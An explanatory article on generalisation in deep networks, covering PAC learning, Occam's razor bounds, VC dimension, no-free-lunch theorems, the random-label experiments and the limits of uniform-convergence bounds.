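# Why deep networks generalise: computational learning theory, singular learning theory and simplicity bias

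## What does it mean for a network to generalise, and why is it surprising?

A machine learning model generalises when it does well on inputs it wasn't trained on. Training adjusts a neural network until it fits a set of examples, and people then use it on new photographs, sentences or patients. It usually does well. Theorists find this hard to explain because the same network could have fitted the same examples in an enormous number of other ways, nearly all of them useless on new cases. Researchers still dispute why training finds a useful one, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific theory of the subject as only now emerging.

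### Networks, training and testing

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through successive layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear operation to the results. The last layer gives the output, such as a label for the image. The parameters are the weights in these sums and the constants added to them, and a large network has billions of parameters.

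Training sets the network's parameters by reducing a loss function, which measures how far the network's output on an example is from the correct answer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a new random batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. Networks trained this way routinely reach zero error on their training examples, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*

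Practitioners split their data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and keep the test set back until the end to estimate how well the chosen version will do. Keeping it back means that the function is fixed before it is tested, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that the function's error rate on N independent examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is then at most 2·exp(−2ε²N). With 10,000 test images, the chance of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. This bound doesn't apply to the training examples, because SGD selected the function for its success on them. *Feasibility of Learning*, a university lecture by Lin, compares this to a class of 150 students who each toss a fair coin five times. The probability that at least one of them gets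 five heads is above 99%, even though that student's coin is no different from the others.

This arithmetic, like most of the theory, assumes that all training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. Every function then has a definite generalisation error, which is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from the distribution (or, more broadly, its expected loss on one). Some authors use the same name for the gap between training error and test error. The two quantities are equal when training error is zero.

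Generalisation error in this sense doesn't measure how a network performs on inputs from outside the population it was trained on, so a network with a very low error can still fail on them. Lin gives the example of a friend's rule about a stock, which held on 80 of 100 days picked at random from the past ten years. The result is good evidence about the other days of that decade, but it is evidence about next year only if the market keeps behaving as it did. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, distinguishes new samples from the training population, samples from a different population, and new domains in which the rule linking inputs to labels has changed. A picture of a lion on a city street is an unfamiliar kind of sample, and some popular image classifiers get it wrong. Cartoons are a new domain for a network that has seen only photographs.

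### Eight strings and five labels

Lin's lecture gives a small example. The inputs are the eight strings of three bits, and an unknown target function labels each string "yes" or "no", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. The learner is given five labels, yes for 000 and 011 and no for 001, 010 and 100. It must predict the labels of 101, 110 and 111.

Eight functions fit the five labels the learner has seen, one for each way of labelling the three unseen strings. One of them is "yes when the number of ones is even", which gives yes, yes, no on the unseen strings. Another is "yes for 000 and 011 only", which gives no, no, no. Since both fit the training data, the choice between them can depend only on how the learner works. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data.

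In a network, part of that bias is already present before training. Take a small network that reads three bits and answers yes or no. Each setting of its parameters computes one of the 256 functions, and the rule that assigns functions to settings is the parameter-function map. Since the parameters vary continuously, a great many settings compute the same function, and some functions may get a far larger share of the settings than others. Now draw the parameters at random. The probability that the network computes a function f is the prior over functions, P(f). Next, throw away every draw that mislabels any of the five known strings. The probability of f among the draws that remain is the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S), where S stands for the training set:

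P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not.

Here P(S) is the sum of the prior probabilities of the eight functions that fit. Dividing by P(S) doesn't change their relative probabilities, so if one of these functions is more probable than another under the prior, it is more probable by the same ratio under the posterior.

Suppose, for example, that the prior probability is 0.03 for "yes for 000 and 011 only", 0.001 for the even-ones rule and 0.0015 for each of the other six functions. Then P(S) is 0.04, and the posterior probabilities are 75%, 2.5% and 3.75% each. A learner that picks functions with these probabilities has a 75% chance of getting all three unseen strings right if the target is "000 and 011 only", but a 2.5% chance if the target is the even-ones rule. With a flat prior, all eight functions would still be equally likely, and each prediction would have a 50% chance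 of being right. Mingard and colleagues tested a learner with a flat prior on strings of seven bits. After 64 of the 128 labels, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions still fit, and a random choice among them did no better than chance on the remaining 64.

SGD does not search by drawing parameters at random and discarding failures. How closely its results follow the posterior is a matter for experiment.

### The random-label experiment

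A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. The traditional worry is that such models overfit, meaning that they match accidents in the training data and so predict badly on new data. Yet by the mid-2010s the best image classifiers were overparameterised networks, and theorists hoped to find some sense in which these networks were simple despite having so many parameters. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who entered the field at that time, describes the mood as cautiously optimistic.

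Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as ships, frogs and aeroplanes. The collection has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced the training labels with randomly chosen classes, so that a ship might be labelled "frog", and trained the same networks again without retuning the settings. A random label has no connection with its image, so learning such labels cannot help with any new image.

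| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

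With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. With random labels they still reached at least 99%, but their test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* reports that memorising took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. It fitted 95.20% of the random training labels but scored 0.11% on the test images, compared with 59.80% when the same set-up was trained on true labels.

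These figures come from runs without regularisation, which means techniques for reducing overfitting, such as penalties on large weights. Adding them helped somewhat. For example, randomly cropping the training images raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%. But the network generalised well without any of these techniques, so they cannot be the main reason it generalises.

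Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network needs few weights to memorise its training data. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, as cropped in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network in the table has more than ten times as many.

The experiment's two runs used the same architecture, number of parameters and training method, and differed only in their labels. An explanation that refers only to the architecture and training method would therefore have to predict good generalisation in both. Supposing that SGD reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can express does not solve this problem. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a small subset would contain no good fit to arbitrary labels,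 so the networks should have shown high training error on the random ones, but they did not. The same reasoning undermines the classical guarantees of learning theory for networks of this size.

Wilson (2025) finds the result less disturbing, and shows in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that much older methods behave the same way. A Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution directly over functions, can fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, yet still follow a simple trend when the data contain one, if the fitting procedure penalises higher powers more heavily. Wilson is right that very flexible models can generalise well and that this is not peculiar to networks. But a statistician chose the polynomial's penalty, whereas nobody deliberately gave networks a comparable preference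 for simplicity, so its origin still needs an explanation.

Today's language models can be trained on far more text than they can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-type models on random bit strings, which offer nothing to generalise from, and found that the models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 7 terabytes of text. At that rate it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, so it cannot have memorised its corpus and is not overparameterised in the old sense. The ambiguity of the eight strings remains, though, because even trillions of tokens leave most possible inputs unseen, and functions that agree on the corpus can differ on the rest.

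### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, shows that no learner can predict labels for unseen inputs well whatever the target. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version for yes-or-no labels, in which every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on unseen inputs, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight.

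The three-bit example illustrates the whole proof. Whatever a learner predicts for the three unseen strings, one of the eight targets still possible agrees with all three predictions, three disagree with one, three disagree with two, and one disagrees with all three. Across the eight targets, that makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. The total doesn't depend on what the learner predicts, so a learner that extrapolates sensibly and one that does the reverse make the same average number of mistakes.

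The result depends entirely on the equal weighting. If all targets are equally likely, each label is like a separate coin toss, so the labels already seen give no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the uniform average as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They still accept the more modest lesson that any fixed procedure from data to predictions must have an inductive bias, and that no bias suits every target. Wolpert puts the point geometrically in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). A learner's performance depends on an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target. One vector describes the learner and the other gives the probability of each target, and performance is good when the two are well aligned.

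An explanation of generalisation therefore needs a fact about the learner and a fact about the world. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and other data sets into far fewer bits than a plain list would take, which is almost never possible with labels drawn uniformly at random. Real targets, then, tend to have short descriptions. As for the learner, they found that even language models with random, untrained parameters favour number sequences with short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues warn against moving too quickly from one fact to the other. The match between a network's bias and the world has to be established separately. Calling the bias "simplicity" makes it seem like good scientific method, but they know of no theorem showing that an individual function's simplicity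 in itself makes it likely to predict well. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in.

### Two questions and three accounts

Daniel Murfet separated two questions about generalisation in an exchange with Joar Skalse under the online essay *my criticism of singular learning theory*. The first is how a model that is flexible enough to memorise its data can generalise well at all. The second is why neural networks, out of all the models with that flexibility, do generalise well on natural data. The distinction is useful because an answer to the first may hold for polynomials as much as for networks, while an answer to the second has to involve the particular parameter-function map of neural networks and the kind of data that people train them on.

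In their 1994 textbook on learning theory, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani start from a hypothesis class, the set of functions a learner can output. If the class is not too rich, they prove how many examples are enough for low generalisation error with high probability, for any distribution of inputs. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends Bayesian statistics to models in which different parameters can give the same function. He proves that, with large samples, the effective complexity of such a model can be well below what its parameter count suggests. Chris Mingard and co-authors measure which functions networks compute with random parameters and after training. They argue that a strong bias towards functions with short descriptions, together with structure in real data, explains much of the networks' success.

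## What does Kearns and Vazirani's theory guarantee from a finite sample?

Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in *An introduction to computational learning theory*, work out how many training examples a learner needs before a good fit makes a low generalisation error likely. They also consider computing time. For some hypothesis classes that need only a modest sample, a computer almost certainly cannot find a fitting function in reasonable time.

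### Probably approximately correct learning

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, use the example of learning what "medium build" means. Suppose a man has a medium build if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. The learner knows that the right rule is a rectangle on a chart of height against weight, with sides parallel to the axes, but it doesn't know these limits. It sees the height and weight of some randomly chosen men, each labelled as having a medium build or not, and has to find a rule that works for other men.

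The right rule is the target concept, c, and the set of rules that it might be is the concept class, C. Inputs come independently from an unknown distribution D. The learner outputs a rule of its own, the hypothesis h, whose generalisation error is

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner for C if, given enough examples, it outputs with probability at least 1−δ a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. This must hold for every target in C, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition allows for both error (ε) and failure (δ). Some inputs are so rare that a learner may never see them, so it can't be sure of getting everything right. It may also draw a very unrepresentative sample,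 so even approximate success can't be certain.

An efficient PAC learner must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of the inputs and the size of the target's description. The definition allows any distribution D, but it uses the same D for training and for measuring error.

To learn what counts as medium build, the learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains every man labelled "medium". This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it misclassifies only men who fall in the gap. We can mark off a strip along each inside edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough that a random man falls in it with probability ε/4. If the sample includes at least one man from each of the four strips, the whole gap lies within the strips, and the error is at most ε. A sample of m men misses a given strip with probability (1−ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4). The chance of missing at least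 one of the four is therefore at most 4e^(−εm/4), which falls to δ when m reaches (4/ε)·ln(4/δ). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 480 men are enough, however heights and weights are distributed in the population.

Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC model in 1984 in "A Theory of the Learnable". Mathematical models of learning already existed, and Servedio sees Valiant's main innovation as requiring a theory to account for both the data and the computation that learning takes. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had earlier studied how quickly observed frequencies approach true probabilities for a whole class of events at once. Blumer and colleagues combined the two lines of work and also proved the theorems that the textbook presents under the name Occam's razor.

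### Why a small class needs few examples

The simplest general result applies to any learner that always picks, from a finite hypothesis class H, a hypothesis that agrees with all m training examples. It appears in the textbook's second chapter, *Occam's Razor*, and has a short proof.

We call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. A particular bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1−ε. The m examples are independent, so it labels them all correctly with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

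The learner might output any hypothesis that survives in this way, so what matters is the chance that at least one bad hypothesis survives. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

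m ≥ (1/ε)·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1−δ that every hypothesis that fits the sample has an error of at most ε, whichever one the learner chooses.

Suppose the inputs are made of 20 yes-or-no variables and the target is a conjunction, meaning a rule such as "x₃ is true and x₇ is false". Each variable can appear in the rule as it is, appear negated or be absent, so there are at most 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of 3²⁰ is 21.97. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (21.97 + 4.61)/0.05, or 532 examples, although there are more than a million possible inputs. Any one bad conjunction fits 532 random examples with a probability of at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹², so even if there were 3.5 billion bad conjunctions, the chance that at least one fits all the examples would be less than 1%.

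A simple algorithm finds a conjunction that fits. It starts with a rule that contains all 40 conditions ("x₁ is true", "x₁ is false" and so on) and therefore accepts nothing. It ignores the negative examples, and for each positive example it deletes every condition that the example violates. It never deletes a condition that belongs to the target, because positive examples satisfy all of those. Its rule is therefore always at least as strict as the target and can't accept a negative example.

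If the 150 students each toss a fair coin 20 times instead of five, then by the union bound the chance that any of them gets all heads is at most 150/2²⁰, or about one in 7,000. All heads would then be good evidence of an unusual coin, even though the observer picked the student after seeing the results. The number of tosses needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of students, just as the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

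The formula also gives the price of a stronger guarantee. Halving ε in the 20-variable example doubles the requirement to 1,064. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million costs much less, and raises it from 532 to 716. A large class, on the other hand, can make the theorem useless. If H contains every possible function of the 20 variables, then |H| is 2 to the power 1,048,576 and the theorem asks for about 14.5 million examples. That is nearly fourteen times the number of possible inputs.

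The proof counts the hypotheses in H before any data arrive, so H must not depend on the sample. If someone saw the labels and then defined H to contain only the function the learner chose, ln|H| would be zero, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Compression and prediction

A preference for simple hypotheses can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 variables but the target uses only three conditions. The deletion algorithm may output any of 3¹⁰⁰⁰ conjunctions, so with the same ε and δ as before it needs about 22,000 examples. There are only about 1.3 billion conjunctions of three conditions or fewer, and a learner that always found one of these that fits the examples would need 513. In general, though, finding the smallest conjunction that fits is computationally hard.

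*Occam's Razor* describes a compromise that David Haussler devised. The deletion algorithm runs first and leaves a long list of conditions that every positive example meets. The learner then picks the condition on this list that rules out the most negative examples, next the one that rules out the most of those remaining, and so on until none remain. If the target has s conditions, this greedy method picks at most about s·ln m conditions. For the 1,000-variable problem that means at most 24, and the counting theorem requires about 2,650 examples. The learner runs fast and doesn't have to know in advance that three conditions are enough.

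An Occam algorithm is the general form of this idea. Given m labelled examples, it outputs a hypothesis that fits them all and whose description is short, where "short" means that its length in bits is at most

(n·size(c))^α · m^β, with α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1.

Here n is the size of an input and size(c) is the length of the target's shortest description. The important condition is that β is less than 1. It makes the hypothesis a compressed version of the labels when m is large, because the m inputs and the hypothesis together determine all m labels.

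The theorem shows that every efficient Occam algorithm is also an efficient PAC learner. This is because there are few short descriptions. For example, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions of 100 bits. A hypothesis with an error above 5% fits 2,000 random examples with a probability of at most 0.95²⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the chance that any bad 100-bit hypothesis fits them all is less than one in a hundred trillion. In general, the logarithm of the number of available hypotheses grows like m^β, while the evidence against each bad one grows in proportion to m. Since β is less than 1, a large enough sample makes it unlikely that any bad hypothesis fits. The number of examples needed grows with the other quantities raised to the power 1/(1−β), which is 2 when β is 1/2 and 10 when β is 0.9.

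A lookup table also fits every training example. It stores each input with its label and gives a fixed answer, such as "no", for anything else. But it takes n+1 bits per example, so its length grows in proportion to m and β would have to be 1. For 2,000 examples of 20 bits each, the table fills 42,000 bits. There are far more descriptions of that length than 2,000 examples could rule out, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the table's predictions.

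Kearns and Vazirani present the result as a formal justification of Occam's razor, "albeit in a restricted setting". But the proof uses only the number of hypotheses, so any 2¹⁰⁰ functions chosen in advance would get the same guarantee, however convoluted. Short descriptions help because there are few of them, and only if one fits the data.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The counting theorem gives no finite bound for rectangles, because there are infinitely many of them, which makes ln|H| infinite. Yet 480 examples were enough to learn one. The textbook's third chapter, *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, replaces the number of hypotheses with a measure of how many ways they can label a finite set of points.

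A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, an interval on a line labels the points inside it "yes" and all others "no". Intervals can produce all four possible labellings of two points. But no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

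The VC dimension of rectangles with sides parallel to the axes is 4. Such rectangles can produce all 16 labellings of four points arranged like the tips of a plus sign. Among any five points, one lies within the smallest rectangle around the other four, so no rectangle can include those four and leave it out. Rectangles cannot shatter four points in a row, but this doesn't lower their VC dimension, because the definition requires only one shattered set of size d.

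If d is finite, the class quickly runs out of ways to label larger sets. A result known as Sauer's lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

ways, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. When m is at least d, this sum is no more than (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m, whereas the number of all possible labellings is 2^m.

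| Points | Labellings by intervals (d = 2) | Upper limit for rectangles (d = 4) | All possible labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 56 | 386 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 6,196 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 4,087,976 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

To turn this into a guarantee, the proof has to reduce an infinite class to its labellings of a finite set, which it does using a hypothetical second sample. Suppose a hypothesis with error above ε fits all m training examples. On a second sample of m examples, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes with probability at least 1/2. It is therefore enough to show that making no mistakes on one sample and at least εm/2 on the other is unlikely.

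Only the labellings of these 2m points now matter, and there are at most (2em/d)^d of them. Since the draws are independent, one can pool all 2m points and deal them at random into two batches. For any one labelling, the chance that every mistake lands in the second batch is at most 2^(−εm/2), much like the chance that a coin lands the same way every time. By the union bound, the probability that some bad hypothesis fits the training examples is at most

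2·(2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

The polynomial factor grows more slowly than the exponential one shrinks, so the product falls below δ once m is of the order of (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) + (d/ε)·ln(1/ε). Blumer and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants, by which the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) is enough. For rectangles, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 5,135 examples, more than ten times the 480 from the direct argument. The general bound is loose because it holds for every class of VC dimension 4 and every learner that fits its data.

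Its dependence on d is tight, however, because any PAC learner for a class of VC dimension d needs at least a constant times d/ε examples in the worst case. The proof uses d points that the class shatters. The distribution D puts probability 1−8ε on one of them and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the others, the rare points. A coin toss decides the label of each rare point, and every outcome is a possible target because the class shatters the points. The labels the learner has seen therefore give it no information about the rest, which it can only guess. This is the no-free-lunch argument applied to a shattered set. Until the learner has seen about half of the rare points, its error is at least ε with probability at least 1/2. Rare points turn up in only a fraction 8ε of the draws, so seeing half of them takes at least on the order of d/ε examples.

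Together the two bounds show that a class is learnable from a finite sample, whatever the distribution and the target, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Blumer and colleagues prove this equivalence. Shalizi, in *How to Build a Better Guesser*, a 1999 review of the textbook, remarks that computers can efficiently learn some classes of infinite VC dimension. The two statements are compatible because the first requires one sample size that works for every target in the class, while the second allows the sample to grow with the complexity of the target. Convex polygons, for instance, have infinite VC dimension, since a polygon with enough sides can pick out any subset of points on a circle, but an efficient algorithm can learn any particular polygon if the sample may grow with the number of its sides.

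The chapter also applies the theory to neural networks built from threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some level and 0 otherwise. With s units of r inputs each, the VC dimension is at most 2(rs + s)·log₂(es). Since rs + s is the number of adjustable parameters, the resulting bound requires more training examples than parameters, a condition that overparameterised networks fail by definition.

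### When no hypothesis is perfect

Shalizi also points out that the book assumes, partly for convenience, that some available hypothesis matches the target exactly. Real problems seldom meet this condition. Doctors may disagree about a heart trace, and two patients with identical traces may have different outcomes, so even the best rule in H makes some mistakes. Learning theorists call this the agnostic case. The learner then looks for the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training set, and the goal is for it to do almost as well on new inputs.

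The proof for a finite class has to change, because a single mistake no longer eliminates a hypothesis. Hoeffding's inequality takes the place of (1−ε)^m. For any one hypothesis, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m). A union bound over H then gives the condition that Gomes, in *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, states for this case:

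m ≥ (1/(2ε²))·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here ε limits the gap between training error and true error. For conjunctions of 20 variables, again with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the number of examples required rises from 532 to 5,316 because 1/(2ε²) replaces 1/ε. One error is enough to rule out a rule that should never fail, but telling an error rate of 20% from one of 25% requires estimating both rates, and the random error in those estimates shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

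The guarantee is also weaker, because it ensures only that the training error is a reliable estimate of the true error. If the best conjunction gets 30% of inputs wrong, no amount of data will bring the learner's error below 30%. A richer class may contain a better hypothesis, but its ln|H| is larger, so the learner needs more data to make the training error equally reliable.

### Enough data may not be enough

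The bounds so far give the number of examples needed, provided the learner can find a hypothesis that fits them. Finding one is quick for conjunctions, but for other classes it may take longer than any computer could run.

Sometimes learning is difficult because the answer must take a particular form. One example is rules made of three conjunctions joined by "or", which computer scientists call 3-term DNF formulas. Over 20 variables there are at most 3⁶⁰ of them, so about 1,411 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But finding a formula of this form that fits the examples is as hard as deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Computer scientists know no fast method for that problem and doubt that one exists.

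The difficulty disappears if the learner may answer in another form. Multiplying out the three conjunctions turns any such rule into a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause joins at most three conditions by "or". Kanade's university lecture notes, *Computational Learning Theory*, compare the two forms. With the second form, a learner can use extra data to make up for a shortage of computing time. It treats each possible clause as a new variable and runs the deletion algorithm for conjunctions, which is fast, but the hypothesis class is much larger. With 20 variables there are 9,920 possible clauses and up to 2⁹⁹²⁰ lists of them, so the counting theorem now requires about 138,000 examples, roughly a hundred times as many as before.

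Some classes can't be learned efficiently whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved the first such results, which the textbook covers in the chapter "Inherent unpredictability". Their argument relies on the functions that keep encrypted messages secret.

Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can then take a number x and compute y, the remainder when x³ is divided by N. If the primes are suitable, anyone who knows them can easily recover x from y. Nobody knows a fast way to do this without the primes, and RSA encryption depends on this kind of difficulty. Recovering x can be treated as a learning problem in which the input is y and the label is one binary digit of x. An eavesdropper who knows only N can produce any number of labelled examples by choosing x first and then computing y. If an efficient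 PAC learner existed for this class, the eavesdropper could train one predictor for each digit, with a small enough error on each, and combine their outputs to recover x from most values of y. That would break the encryption, so if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner exists, whatever form its hypotheses take.

If N has 2,048 binary digits, there are at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ such functions for any given digit of x, one for each N. The counting theorem therefore requires only about 28,500 examples at the usual ε and δ. The target function also has a short description, because a small circuit with the secret primes built in can compute it. So a computer may be unable to learn a rule even when the rule is short and there is plenty of data.

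The same reasoning covers more familiar classes, such as finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and keep track of a limited number of states. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of notes for a school on logic and learning, points out that learning them takes only polynomially many examples, but that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions. Shalizi explains that this hardness affects any class of functions with more than a certain minimum of computing power. It applies to neural networks of modest size because they can also carry out the cryptographic computation.

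These results concern the worst case. They show that there are targets and distributions on which no efficient learner succeeds, and cryptographers deliberately choose theirs to be this hard. The labels of photographs aren't chosen that way, so SGD's success on them doesn't contradict the theory. Learning can also become easier when the learner gets its data differently. In the textbook's chapter "Learning finite automata by experimentation", the learner chooses inputs and asks for their labels, which makes automata efficiently learnable even though random examples alone do not.

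## Why do those guarantees say so little about large networks, and can they be repaired?

The size of the hypothesis class is the obstacle to a useful guarantee for data such as photographs and handwriting. Computing time is not, since SGD readily finds networks that fit such data. For example, a network might take a 28-by-28 grey image as 784 input numbers, pass them through two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and give one yes-or-no answer. If it is fully connected, meaning that each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the previous layer, it has 1,854,465 parameters. With each parameter stored in 32 bits, the network can compute at most 2^59,342,880 different functions. Then ln|H| is about 41 million, and the counting theorem requires about 820 million examples for an error of 5%.

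Far fewer examples are enough in practice. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) trained networks on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A fully connected network with one hidden layer got 3.1% of new images wrong. For the larger network above, the counting theorem guarantees only that the error rate after 10,000 examples is below about 4,100. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. Storing the parameters less precisely doesn't solve the problem, because even at one bit per parameter the theorem would require about 26 million examples.

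### Finite does not mean small

The VC dimension does no better. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives the known bounds on the largest VC dimension of such networks with W parameters in L layers, which are W·L·log(W/L) from below and W·L·log W from above, up to constant factors. For the network above, which has three layers of weights, these expressions come to about 74 million and 80 million with natural logarithms.

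Since the two limits nearly meet, a better proof can't lower the figure by much. In the worst case, learning takes about d/ε examples, so for some distributions and targets a network of this size really would need an enormous sample, though not for handwritten digits. The guarantee requires so many examples because it covers every distribution and every target.

Yang and colleagues prove similar limits for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer uses an operation called attention to pass information between positions in a text. Their proof assumes hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the positions with the highest score, whereas working models spread attention more smoothly. For inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most a constant times L·W·log(TW). The proof divides the possible parameter settings into regions. Within a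 region, every attention ranking is fixed and every ReLU unit stays either on or off, so the output is a polynomial in the parameters, and a classical theorem limits how many labellings polynomials can produce. The nearly matching lower limit comes from a transformer that uses its input as a lookup table. Each lookup picks one of T stored patterns, which determines about log₂T labels.

*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) covers far more architectures, including transformers with ordinary attention and a fixed input length. It requires each operation in the network to satisfy a condition from mathematical logic that rules out endless oscillation. The usual operations all satisfy this condition. A sine wave on the whole line violates it, and sine waves with one adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension. When the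 condition holds, C·(K + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring training error within ε of true error for every setting of the parameters, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is a universal constant and K depends on the architecture. The theorem shows that K is finite but gives no useful value for it, and K may run to billions. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish one standard architecture from another.

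### Bounds that grow with more data

Rademacher complexity takes account of the actual inputs by measuring how well a class of functions can fit random labels on the inputs in the sample, but it also gives a vacuous bound for ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that these networks fit random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its highest possible value.

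Theorists turned to bounds that depend on the network that training produces. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published one in 2017, and Behnam Neyshabur and co-authors published another soon after. These bounds are low when the learned weights are small, or close to their starting values, and when the network classifies its training examples by a wide margin, meaning that its score for the right class is well above its score for any other. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a sequel to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, explains that the approach looked promising because networks trained on real labels tend to have both properties.

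Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the size of the training set, m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training images by a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). But the weights moved further from their starting values as m grew, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) grew in proportion to m, so the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 3.3 and raise the bound by a factor of 6.6. The problem was less severe with larger batches. The older parameter-counting bounds, however large, do shrink as m grows.

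### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the method that underlies these bounds and those of Kearns and Vazirani. With high probability over the sample, a uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training error and true error for every hypothesis in the class at once. The natural way to tighten the bound is to shrink the class. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible, keeping only the functions that the learning algorithm would output on typical samples from the distribution. They then construct cases in which all of these functions have tiny true error but the bound is still close to 1.

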